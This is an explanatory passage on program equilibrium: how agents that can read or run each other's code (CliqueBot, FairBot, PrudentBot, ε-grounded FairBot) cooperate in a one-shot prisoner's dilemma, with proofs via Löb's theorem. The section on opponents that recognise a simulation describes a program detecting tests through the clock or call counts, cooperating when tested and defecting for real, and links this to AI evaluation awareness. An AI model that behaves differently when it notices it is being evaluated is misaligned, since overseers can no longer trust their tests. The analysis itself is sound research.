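Limiting program length would make the question decidable in principle, because there would be finitely many opponents to try. But with 100 different characters, there are 10^2000 possible texts of 1,000 characters, which is too many to try in practice.

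Participants in the 2013 tournament disagreed about how much this matters. In the discussion below *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one argued that no analysis of code is guaranteed to reveal anything interesting about an opponent unless the opponent was written to be easy to analyse, and suggested letting each program come with machine-checked proofs of statements about itself. Another replied that a program can still be sure to cooperate with everything that always cooperates and defect against everything that always defects. If all programs halt, it can do this by running the opponent once on any fixed input and copying the answer. But Rice's theorem rules out a program that cooperates with all unconditional cooperators and no other program.

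So usable tests of behaviour have to be approximate. One kind tries a few sample inputs. The contest's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gives an example entry that runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent that recognises that program's text can cooperate with it to pass the test, then defect against the entry. A more cautious test treats two programs as equivalent only after verifying that they are. It can't be exploited, but it rejects equivalent programs when it fails to verify their equivalence.

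### Equivalent only if judged equivalent

Even a perfect test of equivalence would not get the original CliqueBot (A) and the version with reversed branches (B) to cooperate.

| Program | On reading A | On reading B | On reading anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects | defects |
| B | defects | cooperates | defects |

A and B act alike towards every program except A and B themselves. Filan noticed this exception, which is enough to make them behaviourally different.

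Suppose the programmers instead write A* and B*, two texts for the rule "cooperate with any program that is behaviourally equivalent to me", and have a perfect test for equivalence. Whether A* and B* are equivalent then depends on the test's answer. If the answer is yes, each cooperates with the other as well as with itself, so they act alike. If the answer is no, each cooperates with itself and defects against the other, so they act differently. Both answers are consistent, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

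One option is to change what counts as a program's input. In the set-up of van der Hoek and colleagues, a program receives its own text as well as its opponent's. A and B then compute the same function, "cooperate if the two texts are equal", so they are equivalent. They still defect against each other because they compare texts, but the change would help A* and B*, which would apply the same rule to the same pair of texts and so count as equivalent. However, A* and B* would still depend on a comparison that no procedure can carry out in general.

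Filan's own suggestion is to compare programs only by how they treat impartial opponents, meaning programs that treat any two programs alike if those two act alike. CliqueBot isn't impartial, because it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does but has a different text. The comparison therefore leaves out copies of CliqueBot, which are the only programs it cooperates with. Oddly, this means that A, B and a program that always defects all count as the same. An impartial program could cooperate with a CliqueBot only if it also cooperated with unconditional defectors. That may be fair, since a CliqueBot defects against every outsider, but it doesn't help A and B cooperate.

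Behavioural equivalence is also stricter than the funds need. If their programs would cooperate with each other but only Fund 1's would cooperate with some third fund, the two programs are not equivalent, even though the difference doesn't affect what happens between them.

### Conditions on the partner's action

Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that the partner be "identical" with "producing a certain behaviour, given my behaviour". In their model, a player submits a decision tree with a condition attached to each branch. In the funds' one-shot game, each fund needs only a single condition for cooperating, which can refer to its own action as well as the other fund's.

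Two such conditions may refer to each other in a circle, so the model needs a rule for what happens. An outcome is coherent if every fund that cooperates has a true condition and every fund that defects has a false one.

| Fund 1 cooperates if and only if | Fund 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | Fund 1 cooperates | both cooperate |
| Fund 2 cooperates | Fund 1 cooperates | both cooperate, or both defect |
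| Fund 2 cooperates | Fund 1 defects | none |
| Fund 1 cooperates | Fund 2 cooperates | all four combinations |

The most useful condition is "the other fund cooperates". If Fund 2 writes it as "Fund 1 does not defect", the coherent outcomes stay the same, so different wording no longer prevents cooperation. The funds' cause-specific code doesn't matter either. A fund with this condition can't be exploited, because in a coherent outcome it never cooperates while the other defects.

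But when both funds use this condition, mutual defection is coherent too. Rubinstein found this ambiguity in the same rule. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it can't rule out the worse outcome. The payoffs do give some reason to expect cooperation. If the pair of conditions led to mutual defection, Fund 1 could switch to cooperating unconditionally, which would make Fund 2's condition true and raise Fund 1's payoff from 1 to 2. So the pair is a program equilibrium only if it leads to mutual cooperation.

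Van der Hoek and colleagues also consider a more elaborate condition, "if I cooperate, the other does too", and state that it leaves the same two outcomes. By their own definition it should leave only mutual cooperation. If both funds defect, the condition is true in the logical sense, because its first half is false, and so both funds should have cooperated. But there is no coherent outcome when one of the funds meets an unconditional defector. Cooperating makes its condition false, which requires it to defect, and defecting makes the condition true, which requires it to cooperate.

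They prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome whenever the conditions contain no circle, meaning that no decision depends, directly or through other decisions, on itself. This guarantee is of little use to the funds because, without a circle, at least one fund's action doesn't depend on the other's, and the other fund then does best by defecting. Conditions can sustain cooperation in a one-shot dilemma only if they are circular, and uniqueness can fail when they are.

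With more than two players, conditional cooperation can allow free riding. Suppose five funds face a similar dilemma, and each gives to the climate if and only if a majority does. The only coherent outcomes are that all give or none do. If three funds use this rule and the other two give only if everyone does, a third outcome is also possible, in which the three give and the two benefit without contributing.

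Larger groups also make coherent outcomes harder to find. Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is quick, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which one player for each variable chooses true or false. A final player's condition contradicts itself unless those choices make the formula true, so a coherent outcome exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Two funds have only four outcomes to check, and ten have only 1,024.

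The decision trees are far simpler than ordinary programs, and the model does not specify how a real program would check whether its condition is true. The program would have to prove what its opponent will do or run the opponent's code, while the opponent may be trying to do the same to it.

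## Cooperating when a proof shows that the other will

A program can sometimes establish what another program will do without running it, by finding a mathematical proof. Barasz and colleagues build this idea into a program they call FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

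The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. It can express facts about programs because we can code a program's text as a number and the steps of its run as calculations. FairBot has to refer to its own text to state what it is trying to prove, which it does by quining, as Howard's program did.

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists, and cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is easy.

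When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is much harder to predict, because Fund 1's program cooperates only if it can prove that Fund 2's does, and Fund 2's program cooperates only if it can prove that Fund 1's does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen with a version of FairBot that gives up after a fixed length of proof. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. Most of them expected that a proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

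### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ φ if the axioms prove the statement φ, and write □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if we can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then we can prove φ. The condition is harder to meet than it looks. We expect anything provable to be true, but we can't prove this from the axioms for every φ. For example, when φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, "if φ is provable, then φ" amounts to saying that the axioms are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

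The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then φ."

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable.
2. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of φ, because Ψ says that φ follows from Ψ's provability.
3. By the theorem's assumption, φ is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, then φ.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is Ψ itself, so we have just proved Ψ.
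5. Ψ is therefore provable, and by step 3, φ follows.

The self-referring sentence does in a few lines what the endless chain of proofs about proofs seemed to require.

### Where the texts drop out

Let A be the statement "Fund 1's program cooperates with Fund 2's", and let B be "Fund 2's program cooperates with Fund 1's". Barasz and colleagues give this argument for two FairBots that may have different texts:

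1. □A → B, and □B → A.
2. So (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. So A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Only line 1 depends on the programs' source code. To establish it, we have to read each program and verify that it cooperates if a proof of the other's cooperation exists. The remaining lines are the same for any two programs that satisfy line 1.

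The rule "I cooperate if and only if you do" is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot's rule removes this ambiguity by requiring a proof that the other program will cooperate, which is a stronger condition than its actually cooperating. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation is the only consistent outcome. Barasz and colleagues prove that two programs always have exactly one outcome if their actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' actions.

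Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Although this program cooperates by default, two of them defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped.

They left open what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, and Duclaux and colleagues have since found the answer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and its mirror image, the more generous program, cooperates.

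### Two funds with different code

Fund 1 could submit this version of FairBot:

```
Fund1Bot(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof that the opponent, on reading Fund1Bot,
       gives to the climate:
        donate to the climate
    else:
        choose a contractor and clean the streets of Town 1
```

Fund 2 writes a program with the same structure, ending with Town 2. The last line of each program could stand for thousands of lines of cause-specific code. That code doesn't affect the argument, because it runs only if the search fails. Line 1 holds for both programs, so both give to the climate and each fund gets 2. If Fund 1 switches to a program that defects, Fund 2's program finds no proof and defects too, and Fund 1 gets 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

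The funds don't have to share a text, a decision module, a programming language or even a set of axioms. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both sets of axioms can prove everything in some common core, if that core is strong enough for Löb's argument and can itself prove that both sets do this. The funds do need a common definition of cooperating, which here means giving to the climate.

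Proofs also catch some tricks that comparing modules misses. If Fund 1 redefines "donate to the climate" as a payment to a street-cleaning company, there is no proof that its money reaches the climate, so Fund 2 defects. But the proofs depend on a correct description of how the programming language works. If a fund's formal description of Python contained a mistake like the one that let Multicore past CloneBot's check, the fund's program could "prove" that a defector cooperates.

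FairBot still misses cooperation with some partners, including CliqueBot, which defects against every text but its own.

### Limiting the length of the proof

A FairBot that searches through all of the infinitely many possible proofs may never stop, so a practical version considers only proofs of up to k characters. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover this case, because it allows proofs of any length, but Critch (2016) proved a version that does. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p[k] be a statement that mentions k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In the simplest form of the theorem, if we can prove □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all sufficiently large k, then p[k] is true for all sufficiently large k.

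With a limit, failing to find a proof no longer means that none exists. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove even that an unconditional defector defects, whereas a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. A FairBot with a very low limit defects against everyone. Two FairBots cooperate once k passes some threshold, but the proofs by Duclaux and colleagues show only that such thresholds exist and don't compute them. A high limit is enough because k appears in the argument only as a written number, and the length of a written number grows very slowly with its value. A billion, for example, has only ten digits.

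Critch also identifies what two different agents need in order to cooperate. Each must be fair, which means that it provably cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that the other cooperates with it. A proof is short enough if it fits within k characters plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's text, since a statement about a longer program can take longer to write. (Critch calls this G-fairness, where G is the allowance, not the benefit G.) Any two fair agents cooperate if their proof-length limits are high enough, even if unequal. Fairness doesn't restrict what an agent does when it finds no proof, so an unconditional cooperator is fair too. FairBot avoids exploitation because it also defects when it finds no proof.

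A C++ agent and a Python agent can both be fair, even though they fail the copy test because their texts differ. Fairness depends on what the programs compute, and Peano Arithmetic can describe what a program in any language computes. Once each agent has a formal description of the other's language, it can prove things about the other's actions.

The programs may also randomize their choices. In a variant by Critch and colleagues, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. With q = 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

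### "If I cooperate, you will"

FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues propose another program, CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent does too. CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds this proof, so like FairBot, it can't be exploited. With a high enough limit on proof length, CIMCIC cooperates with both FairBot and another CIMCIC, and they cooperate in return.

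In the model of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, a fund using this condition has no coherent action against an unconditional defector. CIMCIC avoids that problem because it cooperates only if it can prove that its cooperation implies the other's. Against the defector, CIMCIC defects. That makes the implication true, but CIMCIC can't prove it, because a proof would lead it to cooperate, and the implication would then be false.

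*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* classes CIMCIC as similarity-based, like CliqueBot, but says that FairBot can't be interpreted this way. The paper doesn't explain why, and CIMCIC never compares two texts. I think the difference is that CIMCIC's condition relates the two programs' choices, while FairBot's concerns only the opponent's choice. When CIMCIC meets an exact copy, "I cooperate" and "you cooperate" are the same statement about the same program reading the same text, so the condition becomes "if p, then p", which is trivial to prove. Proving that two identical FairBots cooperate requires Löb's theorem. The similarity-based label fits CIMCIC only loosely, though, because CIMCIC also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even if the two have little in common.

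### Partners who always cooperate

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable and still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

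The second proof is difficult because FairBot defects against a defector only when its search finds nothing. Proving that the search will find nothing requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, so PrudentBot uses a stronger set of axioms for this proof. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs that limit the length of the proofs they search for. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot with such a limit, but whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot depends on whether a proof that a search up to length k fails can itself fit within about k characters, which is an open question. If it can't, PrudentBot defects against both.

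A population may not need PrudentBot to keep defectors out. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, in which more successful programs became more common. Every population ended up cooperating fully, usually with a mix of FairBot and unconditional cooperators. This result assumes an answer to open questions of the same kind, and under the opposite answer 95.9% of populations ended up cooperating fully. The set of programs was small and didn't include PrudentBot, so this is only weak evidence about more varied populations.

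### The cost of finding a proof

The simplest search tries every string in alphabetical order, which is far too slow in practice because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues observe that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two FairBots with a smarter search.

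A fund could help by publishing a proof that its program is fair. Every partner could use the same proof, and would only have to check it and combine it with a proof about their own program. But this speeds up only searches that find a proof. Against a defector, FairBot must rule out every possible proof before it defects. If it gives up early, it may no longer be fair, and line 1 of the argument would need a new proof.

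Some later work shortens the proofs themselves. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor, and estimates that the resulting proofs are about three times as efficient. As Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it, the lemma is: if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Here x can stand for "everyone in the group cooperates". Each member cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The lemma has a short proof with no self-referring sentence:

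1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So a proof of x yields a proof of "□x → x", and by the assumption x follows. This establishes □x → x.
3. We have now proved "□x → x", so by the assumption x is true.

AI has also made such proofs easier to write. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, and *Math for AI safety* highlights the automated pipeline that produces cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. The formal work also exposed a mistake in the answer to an "easy" exercise set by Critch and colleagues, about a program that defects if its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They had answered that the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a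 high enough limit, it defects against everyone. Duclaux and colleagues established what the programs do by reasoning about them from outside, however, and still consider it impractical for the programs to run the full search themselves.

### Code that resists proof

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will. Even if the partner is designed to cooperate, both funds get 1 when its code is too tangled for a proof to fit within the limit. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this because it gives designers a reason to write readable code, but that helps only if designers can choose to do so.

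Large neural networks are the most difficult case. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving things about these networks' output may be difficult or impossible. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), puts the practical limit for formal verifiers at roughly 10 million parameters. Beyond that, they run out of time or produce bounds that are too loose, so current language models are effectively unverifiable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. A verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input to guarantee that a property holds for all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs.

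FairBot needs much less than that, because its proof only has to cover how the opponent responds to one input, FairBot's own text. If the network is deterministic, a complete record of its calculation on that input would count as a proof. But a network with a trillion parameters can need around a trillion multiplications for each token, so the record would be far longer than a billion characters. And if the opponent's choice also depends on news reports or messages that can't be predicted, the proof has to cover many inputs.

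Verification of actual language models is still at an early stage. At the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only one behaviour, closing quotation marks. The proof covers a specially constructed component, not the mechanism the original model had learned. It also assumes exact fractions, while chips round their arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee identical results on every chip.

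The funds could avoid most of these problems by keeping the network out of the decision. A short, readable program would search for the proof and control the payment, and the network would choose between local projects only if the search failed. Line 1 would then be a claim about the short program alone. This would be safe only if the network could not alter that program or move the money itself.

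If the network has to make the decision, the partner may have to rely on weaker evidence than a proof. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models read the opponent's code and infer what it does. This avoids searching for a proof but loses FairBot's guarantee, because an opponent can exploit a model that misreads its code.

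## Cooperating after running the other's program

When an opponent's code is too tangled for a proof, a program can still run the code and see what it does. The simplest program of this kind is:

```
CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

Here opponent(CopyBot) is the action the opponent's program returns when given CopyBot as input. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that CopyBot would work if the funds submitted their programs one after the other. If Fund 1 published CopyBot first, it would copy whatever Fund 2 did, so Fund 2 would do best to submit a program that always gives to the climate, and both funds would get 2.

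If both funds submit CopyBot, neither program ever returns an action, because Fund 1's program runs Fund 2's, which runs Fund 1's again, and so on forever. Löb's theorem lets the proof-based FairBot resolve a similar circularity, but CopyBot has no comparable way to stop the loop.

### A small chance of answering at once

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds an exit. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. Fund 1's version could look like this:

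```
Fund1Bot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Climate
    if opponent(Fund1Bot) == Climate:
        return Climate
    else:
        return Local
```

When two such programs run each other, each call has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The call that ends it returns "Climate", the call before it copies that answer, and so on back to the start. Both funds therefore always give to the climate, however small ε is.

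The expected number of calls is 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 0.01. About 1% of chains go past 458 calls, so a fund that treats an unfinished run as a defection must set its deadline well beyond the average.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The last call in the chain corresponds to the first round, and each earlier call copies the move returned by the call after it. The funds still play only once, because the other rounds are simulated on their computers.

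Only one of the two programs needs the exit. If Fund 2 submits plain CopyBot, the chain still ends when a call to Fund 1's program cooperates outright, after about 200 calls on average.

### What a defector gains

Suppose Fund 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Fund 1 switches to a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Fund 2's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the standard form of the game, a fund gets 1 if it defects, plus G if the other fund cooperates. Fund 1's expected payoff is therefore

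(1 − q) + G[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + Gε + q[G(1 − ε) − 1].

If G(1 − ε) is at least 1, this is highest at q = 1, where Fund 1 gets G, the same as before it switched. So no deviation pays as long as

ε ≤ 1 − 1/G.

For the funds, the limit is 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game with G = 3 and gives a limit of 2/3, which matches the formula.

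Within that limit, a smaller ε means more computing and a larger ε means a bigger gift to defectors:

| ε | Expected calls between two such programs | Payoff of an unconditional defector at G = 2 | Payoff of the fund that meets the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Unlike CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot, this program can be exploited, but only slightly, because its owner's expected payoff is at least 1 − ε whatever the opponent does. At ε = 0.01, using the original figures, the owner loses an expected 100 units of utility against a defector but loses 10,000 by missing a chance to cooperate. Compared with CliqueBot, the program is worth that risk if at least one partner in a hundred has different code but would cooperate with it.

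The program also punishes small faults much more mildly than CliqueBot does. If a partner cooperates 95% of the time, the program cooperates about 95% of the time in return, and each fund gets about 1.95.

Like the proof-based FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators instead of exploiting them. Filan found this sad. Oesterheld was less sure, because a strategic opponent might have submitted the unconditional cooperator as part of a larger plan. For example, Fund 2 might pick its program at random from a list. The first program always cooperates, the second runs Fund 1's program against the first and copies the result, the third does the same with the second, and so on. If Fund 1 defects against the first program, it gains 1 when Fund 2 has picked the first, but loses 2 when Fund 2 has picked the second. If each program on the list is only slightly less likely than the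 one before it, Fund 1 loses more than it gains on average by defecting. Oesterheld accepted that in a real tournament, where many entrants simply write poor programs, exploiting unconditional cooperators usually makes sense.

Filan also thought it wasteful for two programs to call each other a hundred times only to reach an obvious answer. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and return "cooperate" without making the calls. That would require some analysis of the opponent's code, though much less than a general search for proofs.

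### Different causes, one interface

Fund1Bot never compares texts, so it doesn't matter that Fund 2's program contains thousands of lines about Town 2. It also doesn't matter if the decision comes from a neural network that nobody can prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues regard this, and how easy the program is to write, as practical advantages over proofs. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program in five lines of Python.

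Running the program also defeats one of the tricks that worked against a shared decision module. If Fund 2's local code feeds the module a false estimate of G to make it defect, Fund 1 will see the defection when it runs all of Fund 2's program.

The funds still have to share three things. The first is access to code that runs. Fund 1 doesn't need to read the code, so Fund 2 could keep it secret and let Fund 1 query the program. But Fund 1 would then need some assurance that the program answering its queries is the one that will control the money.

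They also need a way for each program to call the other. A Python program and a C++ program can call each other if both accept an opponent in an agreed format and return an action. Returning an action must be separate from carrying it out, or Fund 1 would trigger a real donation every time it simulated Fund 2.

Finally, they need to agree on which action counts as cooperating. Oesterheld stressed to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels to a program. Two programs that return "Local" with probability ε and otherwise copy each other will always defect, by the same reasoning that makes two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate. If Fund 1's program mistakenly swaps "Climate" and "Local" when it interprets Fund 2's output, while Fund 2's program interprets Fund 1's correctly, the answer flips at every second call. With ε = 0.01, each fund then gives to the climate only about half the time,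 and each gets about 1.5. As with a shared decision module, the label must also match what happens to the money.

### Opponents that recognise a simulation

The equilibrium depends on a program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. If Fund 1's program could tell the difference, it could return "Climate" whenever Fund 2 ran it and "Local" when the money was at stake. Fund 1 would get 3 and Fund 2 would get 0. In the mathematical model this can't happen, because the program receives the same kind of input in both cases. A real program might detect a simulation by checking the clock, counting the calls above it, or seeing whether the payment system responds.

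Duclaux and colleagues make the same point more generally: tests can deter a program from defecting only if it can't distinguish them from the real interaction. They connect this with evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to notice that it is being tested. For agents that run on language models, this may be the most serious weakness of the approach, and proofs about the program's behaviour in the real game avoid it.

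A program can also be exploited if it simulates the wrong encounter. The sample entry from the 2013 tournament tests its opponent against an unconditional cooperator, and even a program that can't recognise any other program's source code can exploit it. OBot, which Duclaux and colleagues examined, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. It therefore passes the sample entry's test but defects against the sample entry itself. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by simulating how its opponent plays against FairBot.

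### Programs that only run other programs

Cooper and colleagues study what such programs can achieve in general. They call a program simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and if every program it gives them as input is either one of the submitted programs or itself simulationist.

The condition on inputs prevents a program from comparing texts indirectly. Suppose Fund 1 ran Fund 2's ε-grounded FairBot against a third program that cooperates only with texts containing no double spaces. Fund 2's program would run the third program on Fund 2's text and usually copy the answer. Fund 1 would then learn about the spacing in Fund 2's text without reading it. With the condition, a simulationist program treats any two opponents alike if they act alike.

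With three players, the basic method may never finish. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, then at ε = 0.01 it starts an average of 1.98 new simulations. By the tenth level, there are more than 900 simulations on average, and the process has about a 1% chance of ever finishing.

In some games one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program picks one of the other players at random, runs that player's program and copies its move. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first. One simulation isn't enough in another of their games, where one player can punish only by taking money from one of the others and giving it to the third. If that player simulates one opponent and sees it defect,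 it can't tell whether the opponent defected first or was responding to someone else.

### What a shared list of random numbers adds

The programs can simulate everyone if they all use the same list of random numbers. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count, here 2, as its time step. It then runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists. Programs given 0.35, 0.004 are at step 1, and programs given only 0.004 are at step 0, where they act without running anything. Every simulation stops at 0.004, so the tree of simulations can't grow forever.

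The number of runs can still become enormous. At step 99, the average for ε = 0.01, a program in a three-player game would make 4^99 − 1 runs. Nearly all of these are repeats, so a program that stores its results needs only 297.

The programs can now see what every player did at every earlier step, as players in a repeated game can. The original ε-grounded programs see only the opponent's last action, so they can't follow a rule such as "defect forever once anyone has defected". Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that, if the programs share randomness, simulation can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax value.

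This requires more agreement between principals. Filan objected that there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld agreed that this is a disadvantage compared with the original program. If the principals choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond to players in one repeated game, and their behavior is harder to predict. In the proof, the programs may also have to punish a player for using private random numbers, even if the player had a harmless reason.

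### Three pirates without a shared list

If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can no longer sustain every outcome that comparing texts can. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If Pirate 1 defects, it normally gets 14. The other two can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which leaves all three pirates with 9 each. If only one of them hires a lawyer, it has no effect on a defector.

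Suppose Pirate 1 uses a private random number to defect three quarters of the time. The other two pirates simulate it with their own random numbers, so each independently detects a defection at most three quarters of the time. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, Pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both payoffs are higher than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

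Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, provided that programs can't punish others by refusing to halt. The full folk theorem therefore fails under these conditions, and which outcomes remain possible is an open question. Programs that compare texts don't have this problem, because both of the others can always detect a change to Pirate 1's text.

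The two funds don't need a shared list. Each fund's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other's, so only the frequency of punishments matters, not whether they coincide with a defection. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without shared randomness can sustain every outcome in which the players choose independently and each gets more than their minimax value. This includes the unequal arrangement in which one fund always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, although the funds would need a more complex program than Fund1Bot.

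### When one program simulates and the other looks for proofs

Suppose Fund 1 submits the proof-based FairBot and Fund 2, without consulting Fund 1, submits the ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld proves that both programs cooperate. Let A be "Fund 1's program cooperates" and B be "Fund 2's program cooperates", and write □B for "there is a proof of B".

1. □B → A, because Fund 1's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Fund 2's does.
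2. A → B, because Fund 2's program either cooperates outright or copies Fund 1's.
3. So □B → B.
4. So B, by Löb's theorem, and since B is now provable, A follows as well.

Because of the second line, Fund 1 can expect the other program to cooperate if its own does, as it could with a copy, even though the two programs have almost nothing in common. The proof is even simpler if Fund 1 submits CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other's. The second line is that implication, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

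Randomness adds little difficulty. We can treat the coin tosses as an extra input, a string of zeros and ones, and have Fund 2's program cooperate outright if the first seven digits are all zero, which makes ε 1/128. A proof then has only two cases, depending on whether the string begins with seven zeros.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it also requires proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with that defector with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against the unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.95 but defects if θ is 0.995.

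With suitable settings, any two of these four compatible programs also form an equilibrium, which matters for principals who have never been in contact. Two funds that each picked one of four versions of CliqueBot at random would expect 1.25 each, whereas they would always get 2 each if they picked from Oesterheld's four programs instead.

The result doesn't extend to every program that runs its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues examined EBot, a program from the 2013 tournament that first checks whether its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. To cooperate with EBot, the proof-based FairBot would have to prove that its own search fails against that defector, which raises the same open question about proof length as PrudentBot does. If the proof exceeds FairBot's length limit, FairBot defects while EBot cooperates.

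Even the four compatible programs depend on the common interface. A fund that simulates a proof-based partner must also be able to run the partner's proof search and wait for it to finish.

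## Cooperating when a difference score is low enough

Comparing texts, searching for proofs and running the other program all require access to the partner's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a paper from the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues instead give each agent a single number that measures how different the two sides' policies are. The agent decides from that number alone whether to cooperate. This is more realistic, because organisations rarely show each other their complete code. It also suits neural networks better, because most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and a network that had to read another of its own size would need an enormous input.

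### A game played through one number

Each principal submits a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of cooperating, to every possible number. Each agent then receives a difference score, which is low if the two policies are alike. If the agents see the scores d₁ and d₂, Fund 1's payoff is

V₁(π₁, π₂) = E[u₁(π₁(d₁), π₂(d₂))],

where π₁ and π₂ are the policies, u₁ is the base-game payoff as before, and E takes the average over any randomness. The scores depend on the policies and the policies respond to the scores, but this doesn't create an endless loop like CopyBot's. The score compares the two rules as wholes, so it exists before either agent acts.

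The simplest rule is a threshold policy, which cooperates if the score is at or below a set value θ and otherwise defects. Two such policies differ only in their thresholds, so a natural score is the gap between the thresholds plus some noise:

dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ.

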